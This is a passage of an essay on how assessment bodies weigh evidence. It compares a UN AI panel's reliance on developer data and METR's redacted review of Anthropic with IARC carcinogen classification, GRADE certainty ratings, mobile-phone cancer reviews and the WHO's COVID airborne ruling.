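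The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. This protects volunteers' privacy and makes it easier to recruit from industry. Employees of ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco have been IPCC authors, which is useful for a chapter on a subject like storing carbon dioxide underground. But readers have to trust that the committee asked the right questions. They may be willing to in climate science, where thousands of researchers outside the oil companies can check a chapter against open data. Far fewer people outside the AI companies can check a chapter on AI this way.

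### The UN Panel's sources, members and funders

Developer evidence means tests and data that the company behind an AI system produces or controls. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the institutions that could provide independent assessments as "embryonic". Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them for its claims about AI capabilities. They object that the Panel never says how it corrects for this.

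The criticism is fair, but one of their examples is debatable: the estimate of how quickly AI systems are learning to complete longer software tasks. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models and doesn't sell any. METR does depend on developers for early access to models and internal data, so neither "developer evidence" nor "independent" fully describes its work. A panel needs to state both who ran a test and who controlled access to the models and data.

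The Council on Foreign Relations counts four of the Panel's forty members whose main job is at a large American technology company. They are too few to outvote the rest, and they know things that university researchers don't. The greater concern is that a single specialist can settle the wording of a technical paragraph that nobody else in the room feels able to challenge. The resolution that created the Panel did not define its working methods, whereas at the IPCC and IPBES a plenary of member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest.

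The Panel names its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the founder of eBay. Tucker and colleagues found no funding amounts, conditions or declarations of individual members' interests in the *Preliminary Report*. They say this is not evidence of capture. They also disclose that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and their publisher, Tech Policy Press, discloses a grant from Omidyar. Their article therefore discloses more about its authors' interests than the report does about any Panel member's.

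### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

Some of the best evidence on AI is secret, which is a harder problem that disclosing interests and funding would not solve. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

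Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They based this partly on a combined index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions. METR also guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

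Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the findings depended on what was missing. The findings did depend on it, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing the research down, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

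Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. That is right about standards, because companies and their critics must be able to apply them for themselves. But a scientific panel that refused all assessments of this kind would be left with the company's public account, and METR has twice found problems by reading the material behind such an account.

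The more recent case is Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from that summer's models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect that the threshold had been crossed.

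In May, METR (2026) examined the February report, which argued that a Claude model automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was weak evidence anyway. It still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since. A panel should likewise judge a conclusion separately from the case its author makes for it.

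METR, like EFSA in 2015, had read company data that the public could not see, but EFSA had far more power. A company that wants to sell a pesticide must hand over its studies, most of which follow standard protocols that inspectors can audit. Anthropic could refuse METR's requests, and partway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. METR noted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Even an honest evaluator may therefore see only the evidence that the company has chosen.

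A panel could reasonably report METR's main estimate, with its wide range, as the judgement of one outside group with unusual access. It should be more cautious about the 80% figure, because METR called it substantially uncertain, Anthropic's staff did not agree on it, and some of the evidence for weighing AI against other causes is hidden. A second evaluator with no stake in METR's reputation could read the same material and give its own estimate. If the two estimates differed widely, readers would learn how much of the result came from judgement.

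### Rules for admission

The UN Panel could admit a broad range of studies, including company tests and confidential data, but require each finding to be labelled with who produced the evidence, who paid for it and who could check it. For METR's estimate, the label might read "METR, unpaid, using data supplied by Anthropic; only METR and Anthropic have seen all the evidence". METR already tries to mark each place where non-public material influenced a conclusion in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Such labels would not have settled the glyphosate dispute, but they would have shown readers in 2015 how far each side's answer depended on its sources.

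The Panel should trace important claims to the original tests and use reviews, including companies' own summaries, only to find those tests. It could also ask developers to register major evaluations before running them, as pesticide companies must with EFSA. Otherwise, nobody outside a company can tell whether a reassuring result came from the only test run or was the best of ten. The Panel cannot require registration, but it can publish a list of the companies that agree to it.

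The Panel should agree on written terms before anyone reads confidential evidence. The most important are control over its own conclusions and the right to say where redactions matter, both of which METR had. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts of that earlier report on sabotage by AI models. A reader with both can judge whether the redactions change the overall impression. The Panel should also ask for both versions, and for a date when confidentiality ends. Details that could help a competitor in October 2026 may be of little use a year later, when the Panel is writing its next report and could publish them.

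In deciding whose judgement to admit, the Panel would do best to combine IARC's division of roles with the European Medicines Agency's public register. Members employed by AI developers could explain how a test works and correct technical errors, but they would not draft or decide findings about their employer or its competitors. Their declarations would be public. The Panel would have less expertise to draw on when drafting, but it has 36 other members and can invite more specialists. Recusal would also help the Panel get access to unpublished evidence. Anthropic withheld evidence from publication because it might help other developers, and the company is unlikely to show that evidence to a panel if people who work for some of those developers can read it.

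## Combining human, animal and mechanistic evidence

An assessment body has to combine several kinds of evidence into one finding. In June 2024, IARC brought 29 experts from 13 countries to Lyon to assess talc. They had surveys of women who used body powder, an experiment on rats that breathed in talc dust, and tests on human cells. They classified talc in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans" (IARC, 2024).

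IARC working groups follow the Preamble to the *IARC Monographs*, last amended in January 2019 (IARC, 2019). Each group meets for about eight days. Separate subgroups review the human, animal and mechanistic evidence and draft a summary of each. The full group then agrees on a grade for each stream and uses a table to find the class that matches the three grades. Another subgroup describes who is exposed to the agent and how much. This helps members judge how well the human studies measured exposure, but the table does not include exposure.

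### Grading each stream

Human evidence is "sufficient" if studies link the agent to cancer and the group can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. (Confounding means something else explains the link, as when drinkers get lung cancer because many of them also smoke.) The evidence is "limited" if a causal explanation is credible but the group can't rule out those alternatives. It is "inadequate" if the studies are too poor, inconsistent or imprecise to support a conclusion, or if there are no studies.

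The human evidence on talc was limited. Many studies had found more ovarian cancer among women who reported using powder on their genitals. But asbestos may have contaminated some of the powder, and women with cancer may try harder to remember using powder than healthy women do.

The main test for animal evidence is replication. The evidence is normally graded "sufficient" if the agent causes malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. A single well-conducted study can also be enough if both sexes develop tumours. Talc qualified in this way. The evidence is "limited" if there is only one weaker experiment, or if all the tumours are benign.

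Mechanistic evidence is the hardest to grade because there is so much of it. *The key characteristics concept* contrasts the few human and animal studies of a typical chemical with a mechanistic literature of hundreds or even thousands. At two meetings in 2012, IARC's experts looked for traits that known human carcinogens share, and they agreed on ten "key characteristics". A carcinogen may:

1. react readily with DNA and proteins, or turn into something that does so inside the body
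2. damage genetic material (genotoxicity)
3. interfere with DNA repair or make the genome unstable
4. change which genes a cell uses without altering the DNA sequence
5. cause oxidative stress
6. cause chronic inflammation
7. suppress the immune system
8. act through receptors, such as those for hormones
9. let cells divide without limit
10. change how cells multiply, die or get nutrients

The group searches the literature under each heading, which stops members from looking only for the mechanism they already suspect. An agent need not show any minimum number of characteristics. *Moving forward in carcinogenicity assessment*, a workshop report, contrasts carcinogens that work through one distinct mechanism, such as ethylene oxide, with benzene and asbestos, which work through several. *Key Characteristics of Carcinogens as a Basis for Organizing Data on Mechanisms of Carcinogenesis* (Smith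 and colleagues, 2016) reports relevant positive studies of benzene for eight of the ten characteristics. The Preamble warns against relying on oxidative stress alone, because harmless substances can cause it too.

Mechanistic evidence is "strong" if results agree across several experimental systems. The group also records whether the strong evidence comes from exposed people, from human cells or tissues, or only from other experimental systems such as rats. It can also find strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class that includes known or probable carcinogens, or that the process behind the animal tumours does not operate in humans.

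### From three grades to one class

The table below gives the rules in simplified form. The number of agents in each group comes from the July 2026 version of IARC's online database.

| Group | Human evidence | Animal evidence | Mechanistic evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** (135 agents) | Sufficient | Any | Any |
| 1 | Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people |
| **2A** (98 agents) | Limited | Sufficient | Anything from inadequate to strong, if not in exposed people |
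| 2A | Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong |
| 2A | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues |
| 2A | Limited or inadequate | Any | Strong, by membership of a class |
| **2B** (329 agents) | Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate |
| 2B | Inadequate | Sufficient | Limited, inadequate, or strong only in other experimental systems |
| 2B | Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong |
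| 2B | Limited | Sufficient | Strong that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans |
| **3** (498 agents) | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans |
| 3 | All other combinations | | |

IARC classified most of these agents under earlier versions of the rules, because the 2019 Preamble applies only from Volume 124 of the *Monographs* onwards.

Talc had limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence and strong mechanistic evidence in human cells, which makes it a good test of the rules. Here is what happens to its class as the evidence gets weaker:

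| What weakens | Human | Animal | Mechanistic | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Limited | Sufficient | Strong, human cells | 2A |
| Human | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, human cells | 2A |
| Animal | Limited | Limited | Strong, human cells | 2A |
| Mechanistic | Limited | Sufficient | Limited | 2A |
| Human and animal | Inadequate | Limited | Strong, human cells | 2B |
| Human and mechanistic | Inadequate | Sufficient | Limited | 2B |
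| Animal and mechanistic | Limited | Limited | Limited | 2B |
| All three | Inadequate | Limited | Limited | 3 |

Downgrading any one line of evidence would not change talc's class. If faulty memory could account for the whole link with ovarian cancer, the human evidence would be inadequate, but talc would still be "probably carcinogenic to humans" because of the evidence from rats and human cells. If the strong cell results came only from animal cells, however, inadequate human evidence would put talc in Group 2B.

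A change in one line of evidence could be enough to move talc to Group 1. Sufficient human evidence would put it there whatever the other grades. The working group could also move it there if the strong mechanistic evidence came from people exposed to talc, even if the human cancer studies stayed the same.

The same exercise shows that the mouse data in the glyphosate dispute would matter less under the present rules. *Mapping assays to the key characteristics of carcinogens to support decision-making* explains that before 2019 working groups used mechanistic evidence mainly to adjust a class they had derived from human and animal data. The argument over kidney tumours in mice therefore mattered a great deal in 2015, because a group that found limited evidence in both people and animals would have started from 2B. Now, limited human evidence and strong mechanistic evidence give 2A regardless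 of the animal evidence. A working group that graded the human and mechanistic evidence as the 2015 group did would not need to settle which statistical test to use for the mouse tumours.

### Ethylene oxide and dioxin

Ethylene oxide is a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment and factories use to make antifreeze. In 1987 IARC classified it in Group 2A. Studies of exposed workers suggested a link to cancers of the blood and lymphatic system, but this evidence was limited, and it was still limited when a new working group met in 1994. That group nevertheless moved ethylene oxide to Group 1 because of the animal and mechanistic evidence. The gas caused cancer in rodents, and it reacts directly with DNA, so there was little reason to expect human tissue to be unaffected. Blood samples from workers also showed chromosome damage, an early step towards cancer, and the damage increased with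 exposure.

*Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely and can lead to health-protective actions* describes a similar decision in 1997 on TCDD, an industrial contaminant and the most toxic dioxin. Again the human evidence was limited, so the decision also relied on animal and mechanistic data.

IARC reviewed TCDD and ethylene oxide again in 2009. By then the human evidence on TCDD had become sufficient, so the early decision had been right. The human evidence on ethylene oxide was still limited, fifteen years after the 1994 review. That doesn't suggest the 1994 group was wrong, because exposed workforces are small and the cancers are uncommon. But a body that required sufficient human evidence would still have been waiting in 2009. Two cases can't show how often such upgrades are correct.

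Mechanistic evidence can also lower an agent's classification. The weedkiller amitrole causes thyroid tumours in rodents by disturbing their thyroid hormones. A working group concluded that it would not cause thyroid cancer in people at exposures too low to disturb their thyroid hormones. IARC (2019) notes that amitrole was moved down to Group 3 because of such evidence.

### What the rules gain

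Each working group has different members, so without fixed rules one group might treat a pair of rat studies as decisive while another ignored them. With the table, a member who dislikes the class has to challenge a particular grade, and outsiders can see which one. But members know the table while they are grading, so someone could still choose a grade to get the class they want. In a case like talc, they would have to change two grades to lower the class, but raising the human evidence from limited to sufficient would put the agent in Group 1.

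Outsiders can use IARC's rules to infer parts of an assessment that they haven't seen reported. On 4 December 2026, IARC put cannabis smoking in Group 2A. Europa Press' *La OMS considera que fumar cannabis es probablemente cancerígeno* (2026) reports that IARC's working group found limited human evidence, for a type of testicular cancer, and strong mechanistic evidence, including in exposed people. The rules allow Group 1 when such evidence accompanies sufficient animal evidence, so the animal evidence was probably less than sufficient. Two good animal studies with clear results could therefore move cannabis smoking into Group 1 without new data on cancer in people. This is useful for research funders and cannabis companies to know. Reuters' *Cannabis smoking probably causes cancer, WHO research agency says* (2026) reported that shares in four cannabis companies fell by between 1% and 7%.

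The rules also allow an agent to be classified before anyone has studied cancer in exposed people or animals. Strong mechanistic evidence can put it in 2B, and membership of a dangerous class can put it in 2A. Early classification matters more as new chemicals appear faster than researchers can test them in two-year animal studies or thirty-year studies of workers, but it causes some false alarms.

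### What the classes hide

Grading human evidence as "limited" takes a great deal of judgement. IARC gave this grade to both talc and aspartame, although the talc evidence came from many studies that mostly agreed and the aspartame working group had only three studies on liver cancer. The Preamble sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable confidence", so two careful groups could grade the same evidence differently.

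The table also uses only the cancer with the strongest human evidence. An agent with limited evidence for six cancers gets the same human grade as an agent with limited evidence for one, even though evidence for six might well be more worrying.

Neither the grades nor the classes measure how much cancer an agent causes. Mechanistic evidence is "strong" when it is well supported, whatever the agent's potency. "Probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning, so 2A does not correspond to a 70% chance or any other figure. When a working group has data on how cancer increases with exposure, it may summarise them in the text, but they do not affect the class.

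Groups 2A and 2B together contain 427 of the 1,060 agents, about 40%, and the evidence behind these classifications differs greatly. One 2B agent might be linked with cancer in people, though confounding could explain the link. Another might have caused tumours in rats but never have been studied in people. A health ministry would want a better human study of the first, but for the second it might first ask whether anyone is exposed. Users can look up the human, animal and mechanistic findings behind a class in IARC's database, but someone who reads only "possibly carcinogenic" in a newspaper cannot tell which kind of evidence led to the classification.

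### Why no class means "not carcinogenic"

Now that Group 4 has been removed, all agents without enough evidence of harm go into Group 3. Under the Preamble, a Group 3 classification often means that nobody knows whether the agent is harmful, and it is not a finding of safety.

Proving that something does not cause cancer is very hard. Suppose researchers give a chemical to 50 rats and none develops a tumour. If the true tumour rate at that dose were 5.8%, this would still happen about one time in twenty, so the experiment can't rule out a rate that would be catastrophic in a human population. Rats in these experiments usually get far higher doses than people do, which partly makes up for the small number of rats.

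Human studies are larger but also have gaps. A group can grade human evidence as "suggesting lack of carcinogenicity" only if several high-quality studies agree and cover the full range of human exposure. Even then, the conclusion holds only for the cancers, populations and follow-up times studied, and the Preamble adds that no one can ever rule out a very small risk.

An IARC working group may add a sentence calling an agent well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity. It may do this if both human and animal evidence suggest a lack of carcinogenicity, or if animal evidence suggests it and is supported by strong negative results from mechanistic tests relevant to human cancer.

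IARC's Group 3 reflects the limits of the science but informs the public poorly. It includes both chemicals that nobody has studied and chemicals that have passed every test, and only people who read beyond the classification can tell them apart. IARC also chooses agents partly because someone suspects them, so few of those it reviews are likely to have a clean record. A body that people ask about every popular worry would have more use than IARC for a separate label such as "well studied, no sign of harm".

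### Counting streams or weighing them

To put an agent in Group 2A, a working group usually needs at least two of three things: limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence and strong mechanistic evidence. Critics can fairly object that counting types of evidence in this way can put agents in the wrong order.

IARC's table can put the less likely carcinogen in the higher category, as two hypothetical solvents show. The human studies of solvent A fall just short of sufficient evidence, and nobody has tested it on animals or cells. Suppose the results of those human studies are 20 times as likely if A causes cancer as if it doesn't. The human studies of solvent B barely qualify as limited evidence, and their results are only twice as likely if B causes cancer as if it doesn't. Its animal studies are barely sufficient, and their results are four times as likely. If B's human and animal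 results are independent, their combined ratio is 8. Someone who initially gave each solvent a 10% chance of causing cancer should now give A about 69% and B about 47%. Yet the table puts A in Group 2B (possibly carcinogenic) and B in Group 2A (probably carcinogenic).

Even the 8 may be too high, because streams of evidence are often not independent. If dust inflames rats' lungs and the same rats then get lung tumours, the inflammation can count as mechanistic evidence and the tumours as animal evidence, although both come from one experiment.

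Under IARC's Preamble, members of a working group weigh the studies as they grade each stream of evidence, before they combine the grades in a table. They may give better studies more weight, and they give mechanistic studies of people more emphasis than those of other systems. In the table, sufficient human evidence alone leads to Group 1, whereas sufficient animal evidence alone leads only to Group 2B. Group 2A generally requires at least one finding from people or human cells. In exceptional cases the working group may depart from the table if it explains why, so it could put solvent A in Group 2A. It must also say which evidence was pivotal.

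That answers the criticism that IARC treats all evidence alike. But the group still loses detail when it reduces a stream of evidence to one of three or four grades, and it would give up the consistency that the table provides if it used the exception often. A more exact method, however, would need real numbers in place of the invented 20, 2 and 4, and nobody has them for most agents. Coarse grades seem a reasonable compromise if the body always publishes them next to the class.

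I would be less confident about how much a "strong" mechanistic grade should count.

IARC's experts drew up the key characteristics by studying known carcinogens, which shows that carcinogens tend to have them but not how rare they are among harmless substances. In 2017, Richard Becker of the American Chemistry Council, an industry body, and his colleagues tested the characteristics using results from automated cell tests, and found that they predicted carcinogens no better than chance. The Preamble partly answers this by noting that such screening programmes were designed to pick out chemicals for further testing, and by requiring consistent results from several test systems before a working group calls the evidence strong. A better check would be to give working groups the mechanistic literature on well-studied harmless substances and count how often they graded it as strong. An AI panel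 that treated studies of a model's inner workings as an evidence stream would need a similar check, because a warning sign that is equally common in harmless and dangerous models is not evidence of danger.

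## Rating certainty, and how ratings can mislead

IARC's classes leave out the size of an effect, but doctors choosing between treatments need to know both the estimated size and how far to trust that estimate. Most large health bodies, including the WHO, use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence, meaning how sure assessors are that a body of studies gives the true answer.

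### How GRADE works

Assessors use four levels of certainty. High certainty means they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate certainty means it is probably close, low certainty means it may be substantially different, and very low certainty means it is probably substantially different.

The starting level depends on the type of study. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, start randomised trials at high. Observational studies normally start at low. In a trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so those who get it should otherwise resemble those who don't. In an observational study people choose for themselves, or their doctors choose for them, and the two groups may differ in ways that affect their health. Assessors then adjust the rating:

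| Reason | When it applies | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the studies could push the result one way | Down |
| Inconsistency | Results differ and nobody can explain why | Down |
| Indirectness | The studies cover different people, exposures or outcomes from those in question | Down |
| Imprecision | The data fit a wide range of effects | Down |
| Publication bias | Studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed unpublished | Down |
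| Large effect | The risk at least doubles or halves | Up |
| Dose-response | More exposure goes with more effect | Up |
| Opposing confounding | The likely confounders would have hidden the effect, not created it | Up |

A serious problem lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious one lowers it by two. A very large effect, such as a fivefold increase in risk, can raise the rating by two levels, so observational evidence can reach the top. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer starts at low because nobody has randomly assigned people to smoke, but a smoker's risk is at least 15 times a non-smoker's, which is enough to raise the rating to high.

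For an example of rating down, take some experiments on rats and mobile-phone radiation. Belenki and colleagues, at Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS), reanalysed the data on malignant schwannoma of the heart, a rare tumour of the cells that sheathe nerves. ARPANSA's *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026), from the Australian radiation protection agency, describes how they reached their rating:

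1. The evidence started at high, because these were controlled experiments.
2. Belenki and colleagues pooled the experiments that were similar enough. The odds of a tumour were about 9 times as high in exposed rats.
3. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 55, so the data fit anything from a modest increase to an enormous one. GRADE guidance recommends taking off two levels for an interval that wide.
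4. High minus two levels is low, which was the final rating.

Another careful group could have reached a different rating. Under *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), assessors first choose the target of the rating, such as whether there is any effect at all or whether the effect is large enough to matter. Even the lower end of this interval is an increase, so a group that asked only whether the radiation raised the tumour rate might have lowered the rating by just one level, to moderate, because there were few tumours.

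GRADE also rates certainty separately from the strength of a recommendation. When a guideline panel decides how strongly to recommend a treatment, it weighs certainty alongside benefits, harms, costs and what patients want. High-certainty evidence that a drug shortens a cold by half a day might support only a weak recommendation, while low-certainty evidence can support a strong one if patients will probably die without the treatment. An assessment body leaves recommendations to others, but its readers need to know that low-certainty evidence can still justify action.

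### Phones and cancer

In May 2011 an IARC working group put radio-frequency fields, the radio waves that phones and transmitters emit, in Group 2B. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, by Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, traces that decision mainly to two large case-control studies, which compared the past phone use of people with and without tumours. The studies linked wireless phones with glioma, a brain cancer, and with acoustic neuroma, a benign tumour of the hearing nerve. The working group judged the animal evidence limited and the mechanistic evidence weak.

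The WHO later commissioned a set of new reviews, and in 2024 Karipidis and colleagues published the one on cancer in people. It included 63 articles with participants from 22 countries. Mobile phone users had 1.01 times the glioma risk of people who used phones rarely or never, with a confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.13. Risk did not rise with years of use or hours of calls. The team concluded with moderate certainty that mobile phones likely do not increase the risk of glioma or of five other kinds of head tumour.

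The review of animal studies, *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (Mevissen, Ducray and colleagues, 2025), appeared a year later. It covered 52 studies and reported high certainty that the radiation increases glioma and heart schwannoma in male rats. It rated certainty as moderate for lymphoma and for some tumours of the adrenal gland, liver and lung. Much of the evidence comes from experiments by the US National Toxicology Program (NTP). None of its 90 unexposed male rats developed a malignant heart schwannoma, but 5 of 90 did at the highest dose of one type of phone signal, and 6 of 90 at the highest dose of another.

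### Objections to the two reviews

Critics of the human review say that it gave too much weight to studies that measured phone use badly. *They Kept Telling Us What To Do* (2026), from Microwave News, a newsletter long hostile to the WHO's work on radiation, singles out a Danish study that counted people as users if they had a phone subscription. In *Response to the letter from members of the ICBE-EMF* (2025), Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues acknowledge that only 61% of the subscribers checked were regular users, and that 16% of the non-subscribers were too. They say that such errors would only slightly dilute a real effect, turning a relative risk of 1.5 into 1.2. But this would remove more than half of the increase in risk, which seems more than slight.

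The critics also cite a 2024 analysis in which people with more than 896 hours of calls had 59% higher odds of a brain tumour. Karipidis and colleagues answer that the cut-off is arbitrary and that people with tumours tend to overestimate their past phone use. Their better argument is that phones went from rare to almost universal within about fifteen years, so a large effect should show up in national cancer registries. In New Zealand, the incidence of glioma fell slightly between 1995 and 2020. Elwood and Karipidis (2026), in *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization’s programme*, say that these data reasonably exclude a 15% increase in risk across all users, even if tumours take 20 years to appear. A smaller increase, or one confined to a few very heavy users, could still go undetected.

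The objections to the animal review are more damaging. Mevissen and colleagues did not pool results. They concluded that there was an effect on a type of cancer if at least one experiment showed a significant increase, whatever the others showed. BfS's *Spotlight on “Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer”* (2025) illustrates the weakness of this rule with liver tumours. Sixteen studies looked for them, and only one found a significant increase in hepatoblastoma, the tumour behind the moderate rating. Even if the radiation did nothing, sixteen studies with one test each at the usual 5% threshold would have a 56% chance of at least one false positive.

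In *Methodologically solid and analytically rigorous*, Mevissen, Ducray and colleagues (2025) reply that a negative result in mice should not cancel a positive one in rats, because species and even strains respond differently. They cite guidance that assessors generally shouldn't lower a certainty rating for inconsistency when differences in study design explain it. That is a fair reason not to average all the results together, but nearly any two animal experiments differ in some way, so assessors who accept every difference as an explanation will almost never find a result inconsistent. The team issued a corrected version in July 2026 and kept its conclusions.

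New experiments have weakened the case further. In January 2026 Korean and Japanese teams reported no significant increase in tumours in rats exposed to one of the NTP's signals. Three critics, quoted in Microwave News' *Commentary on Japanese-Korean NTP Lite Project* (2026), object that the teams tested only one dose, 4 watts per kilogram, compared with the NTP's highest dose of 6, and used too few animals to detect a rare tumour reliably. Both objections are reasonable. They make the new studies weaker evidence of safety, but they don't justify a "high" rating for the older evidence. Moderate or low seems a fairer rating for heart schwannoma.

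All the main parties were already involved in this debate. Karipidis works for ARPANSA and his co-author Dan Baaken for the BfS, the two agencies that criticised the animal review. Mevissen sat on the 2011 IARC panel, and her co-author Kurt Straif used to run the *Monographs* programme.

### Why the verdicts seem to conflict

Someone who reads "possibly carcinogenic", "likely does not increase the risk" and "high certainty" of cancer could conclude that the scientists contradict one another. Mostly they were answering different questions:

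| Assessment | Question | Starting level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2011 | Can radio waves cause cancer in people? | None | Group 2B |
| Karipidis and colleagues | Does phone use raise the risk of tumours in the head? | Moderate | Moderate certainty of no increase |
| Mevissen and colleagues | Do radio waves cause cancer in laboratory animals? | High | High certainty of an increase in two tumours |

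The first two verdicts are compatible, because 2B requires only some credible evidence of a hazard. The rats behind the third verdict absorbed radiation at up to 75 times the international limit for whole-body exposure of the public, for about nine hours a day over two years. Mevissen and colleagues rated how certain the effect was in rats, and they warned that working out the risk to people from it is "particularly complex". If they had rated the same experiments as evidence about phone users, they should have lowered the rating by at least one level for indirectness.

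The starting levels make the animal evidence look stronger than the human evidence. Both teams used a version of GRADE adapted for environmental hazards, which starts controlled experiments at "high" and these human studies at "moderate". Elwood and Karipidis describe "moderate" as the highest rating observational studies can get. GRADE does allow upgrades for such studies, but a finding of no effect can hardly qualify for one based on a large effect or a dose-response relationship. Human evidence that finds no effect will therefore usually stay below "high", however many people researchers follow.

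One real disagreement remains about how to treat negative experiments, and it could change the IARC class of radio waves. If a new working group found limited human evidence and sufficient animal evidence, the present rules would put radio waves in Group 2A. If it judged the human evidence inadequate and the animal evidence limited, without strong mechanistic evidence, the rules would put them in Group 3. IARC's advisers have twice asked for a new evaluation, but the agency has not scheduled one, according to Microwave News.

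### How the WHO ruled out airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted on social media, under the word "FACT", that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". It said that the virus travelled mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which were too heavy to hang in the air. It advised people to keep a metre apart, wash their hands and disinfect surfaces.

In a scientific brief from the same week, the WHO noted that an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases had not reported airborne transmission. This was weak evidence against airborne transmission, because contact tracers look mainly among people who were close to a patient and have little chance of noticing an infection that crossed a room.

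There were already physical reasons for doubt. The WHO drew the line between droplets and airborne particles at about 5 micrometres, yet a particle of that size takes roughly half an hour to fall 1.5 metres in still air. There were also suspicious outbreaks. On 10 March, 61 members of a choir in Skagit County, Washington, had met for a two-and-a-half-hour rehearsal. Health officials later counted 53 confirmed or probable cases, including the singer who had arrived with symptoms, and two people died. The singers had sat close together and shared snacks, so this outbreak alone could not prove airborne spread, but it was hard to reconcile with a flat denial that such spread occurred.

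In July 2020, 239 scientists backed an open letter by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton that asked health authorities to recognise airborne spread of COVID-19. Within days the WHO accepted that it could not rule out short-range spread through the air in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. According to Nogrady (2024), the WHO publicly acknowledged in October 2020 that airborne transmission was important. Its web page on how the virus spreads first used the word "airborne" on 23 December 2021, according to Nature's *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (2022).

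Some doctors doubted that COVID-19 was airborne because each infected person passed the virus to only two or three others, far fewer than with measles, which is airborne. But tuberculosis is also airborne and spreads much less easily than measles, so a low rate of spread doesn't rule out airborne transmission. Classifying a disease as airborne also calls for hospitals to use special isolation rooms and close-fitting respirators, which were desperately scarce in early 2020. May Chu, an epidemiologist Nature interviewed, said that the WHO tends to be conservative to avoid giving out information that later proves wrong. But its statement that "COVID-19 is not airborne" could also prove wrong, and the WHO issued it without hedging.

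Trish Greenhalgh, a health researcher at Oxford, told *Nature* that the WHO's advisers on infection control relied on their medical training and the prevailing view of how respiratory diseases spread, which led them to discount evidence from aerosol laboratories and outbreaks. Some reviewers also demanded a standard of proof that had not been applied to earlier diseases. In 2021, reviewers funded by the WHO wrote that they could not draw firm conclusions because researchers had rarely grown live virus from air samples. Greenhalgh and five colleagues replied in *The Lancet* that nobody had ever grown measles or tuberculosis from room air either, though doctors accept that both are airborne.

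Soumya Swaminathan, then the WHO's chief scientist, said in November 2022 that the organisation should have acknowledged airborne spread of COVID-19 much earlier, based on the evidence available at the time. In April 2024 the WHO published new terms, developed with other public health agencies. The terms replace the division between droplets and aerosols with "infectious respiratory particles" of any size, which can spread "through the air".

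GRADE did not cause this mistake, but it would have done little to prevent it. It has starting levels for trials and observational studies, but none for a calculation of how fast a particle falls. Assessors who applied it strictly in March 2020 would probably have rated the evidence for airborne spread very low. That rating would have meant that nobody yet knew whether the virus was airborne, whereas the WHO said that it was not. Since certainty is separate from the strength of a recommendation, the WHO could also have advised people to open windows while it waited for better evidence. That advice would have done little harm if the virus had turned out not to be airborne.

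Karipidis and colleagues made better use of evidence outside the usual ranking. They excluded time trends in brain cancer from their main analysis because such trends can't link an individual's phone use to a tumour. But they used the trends to check whether the risks reported in some case-control studies were plausible, and found that increases in risk of more than 50% after ten years of phone use were not.

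### Few trials, many tests

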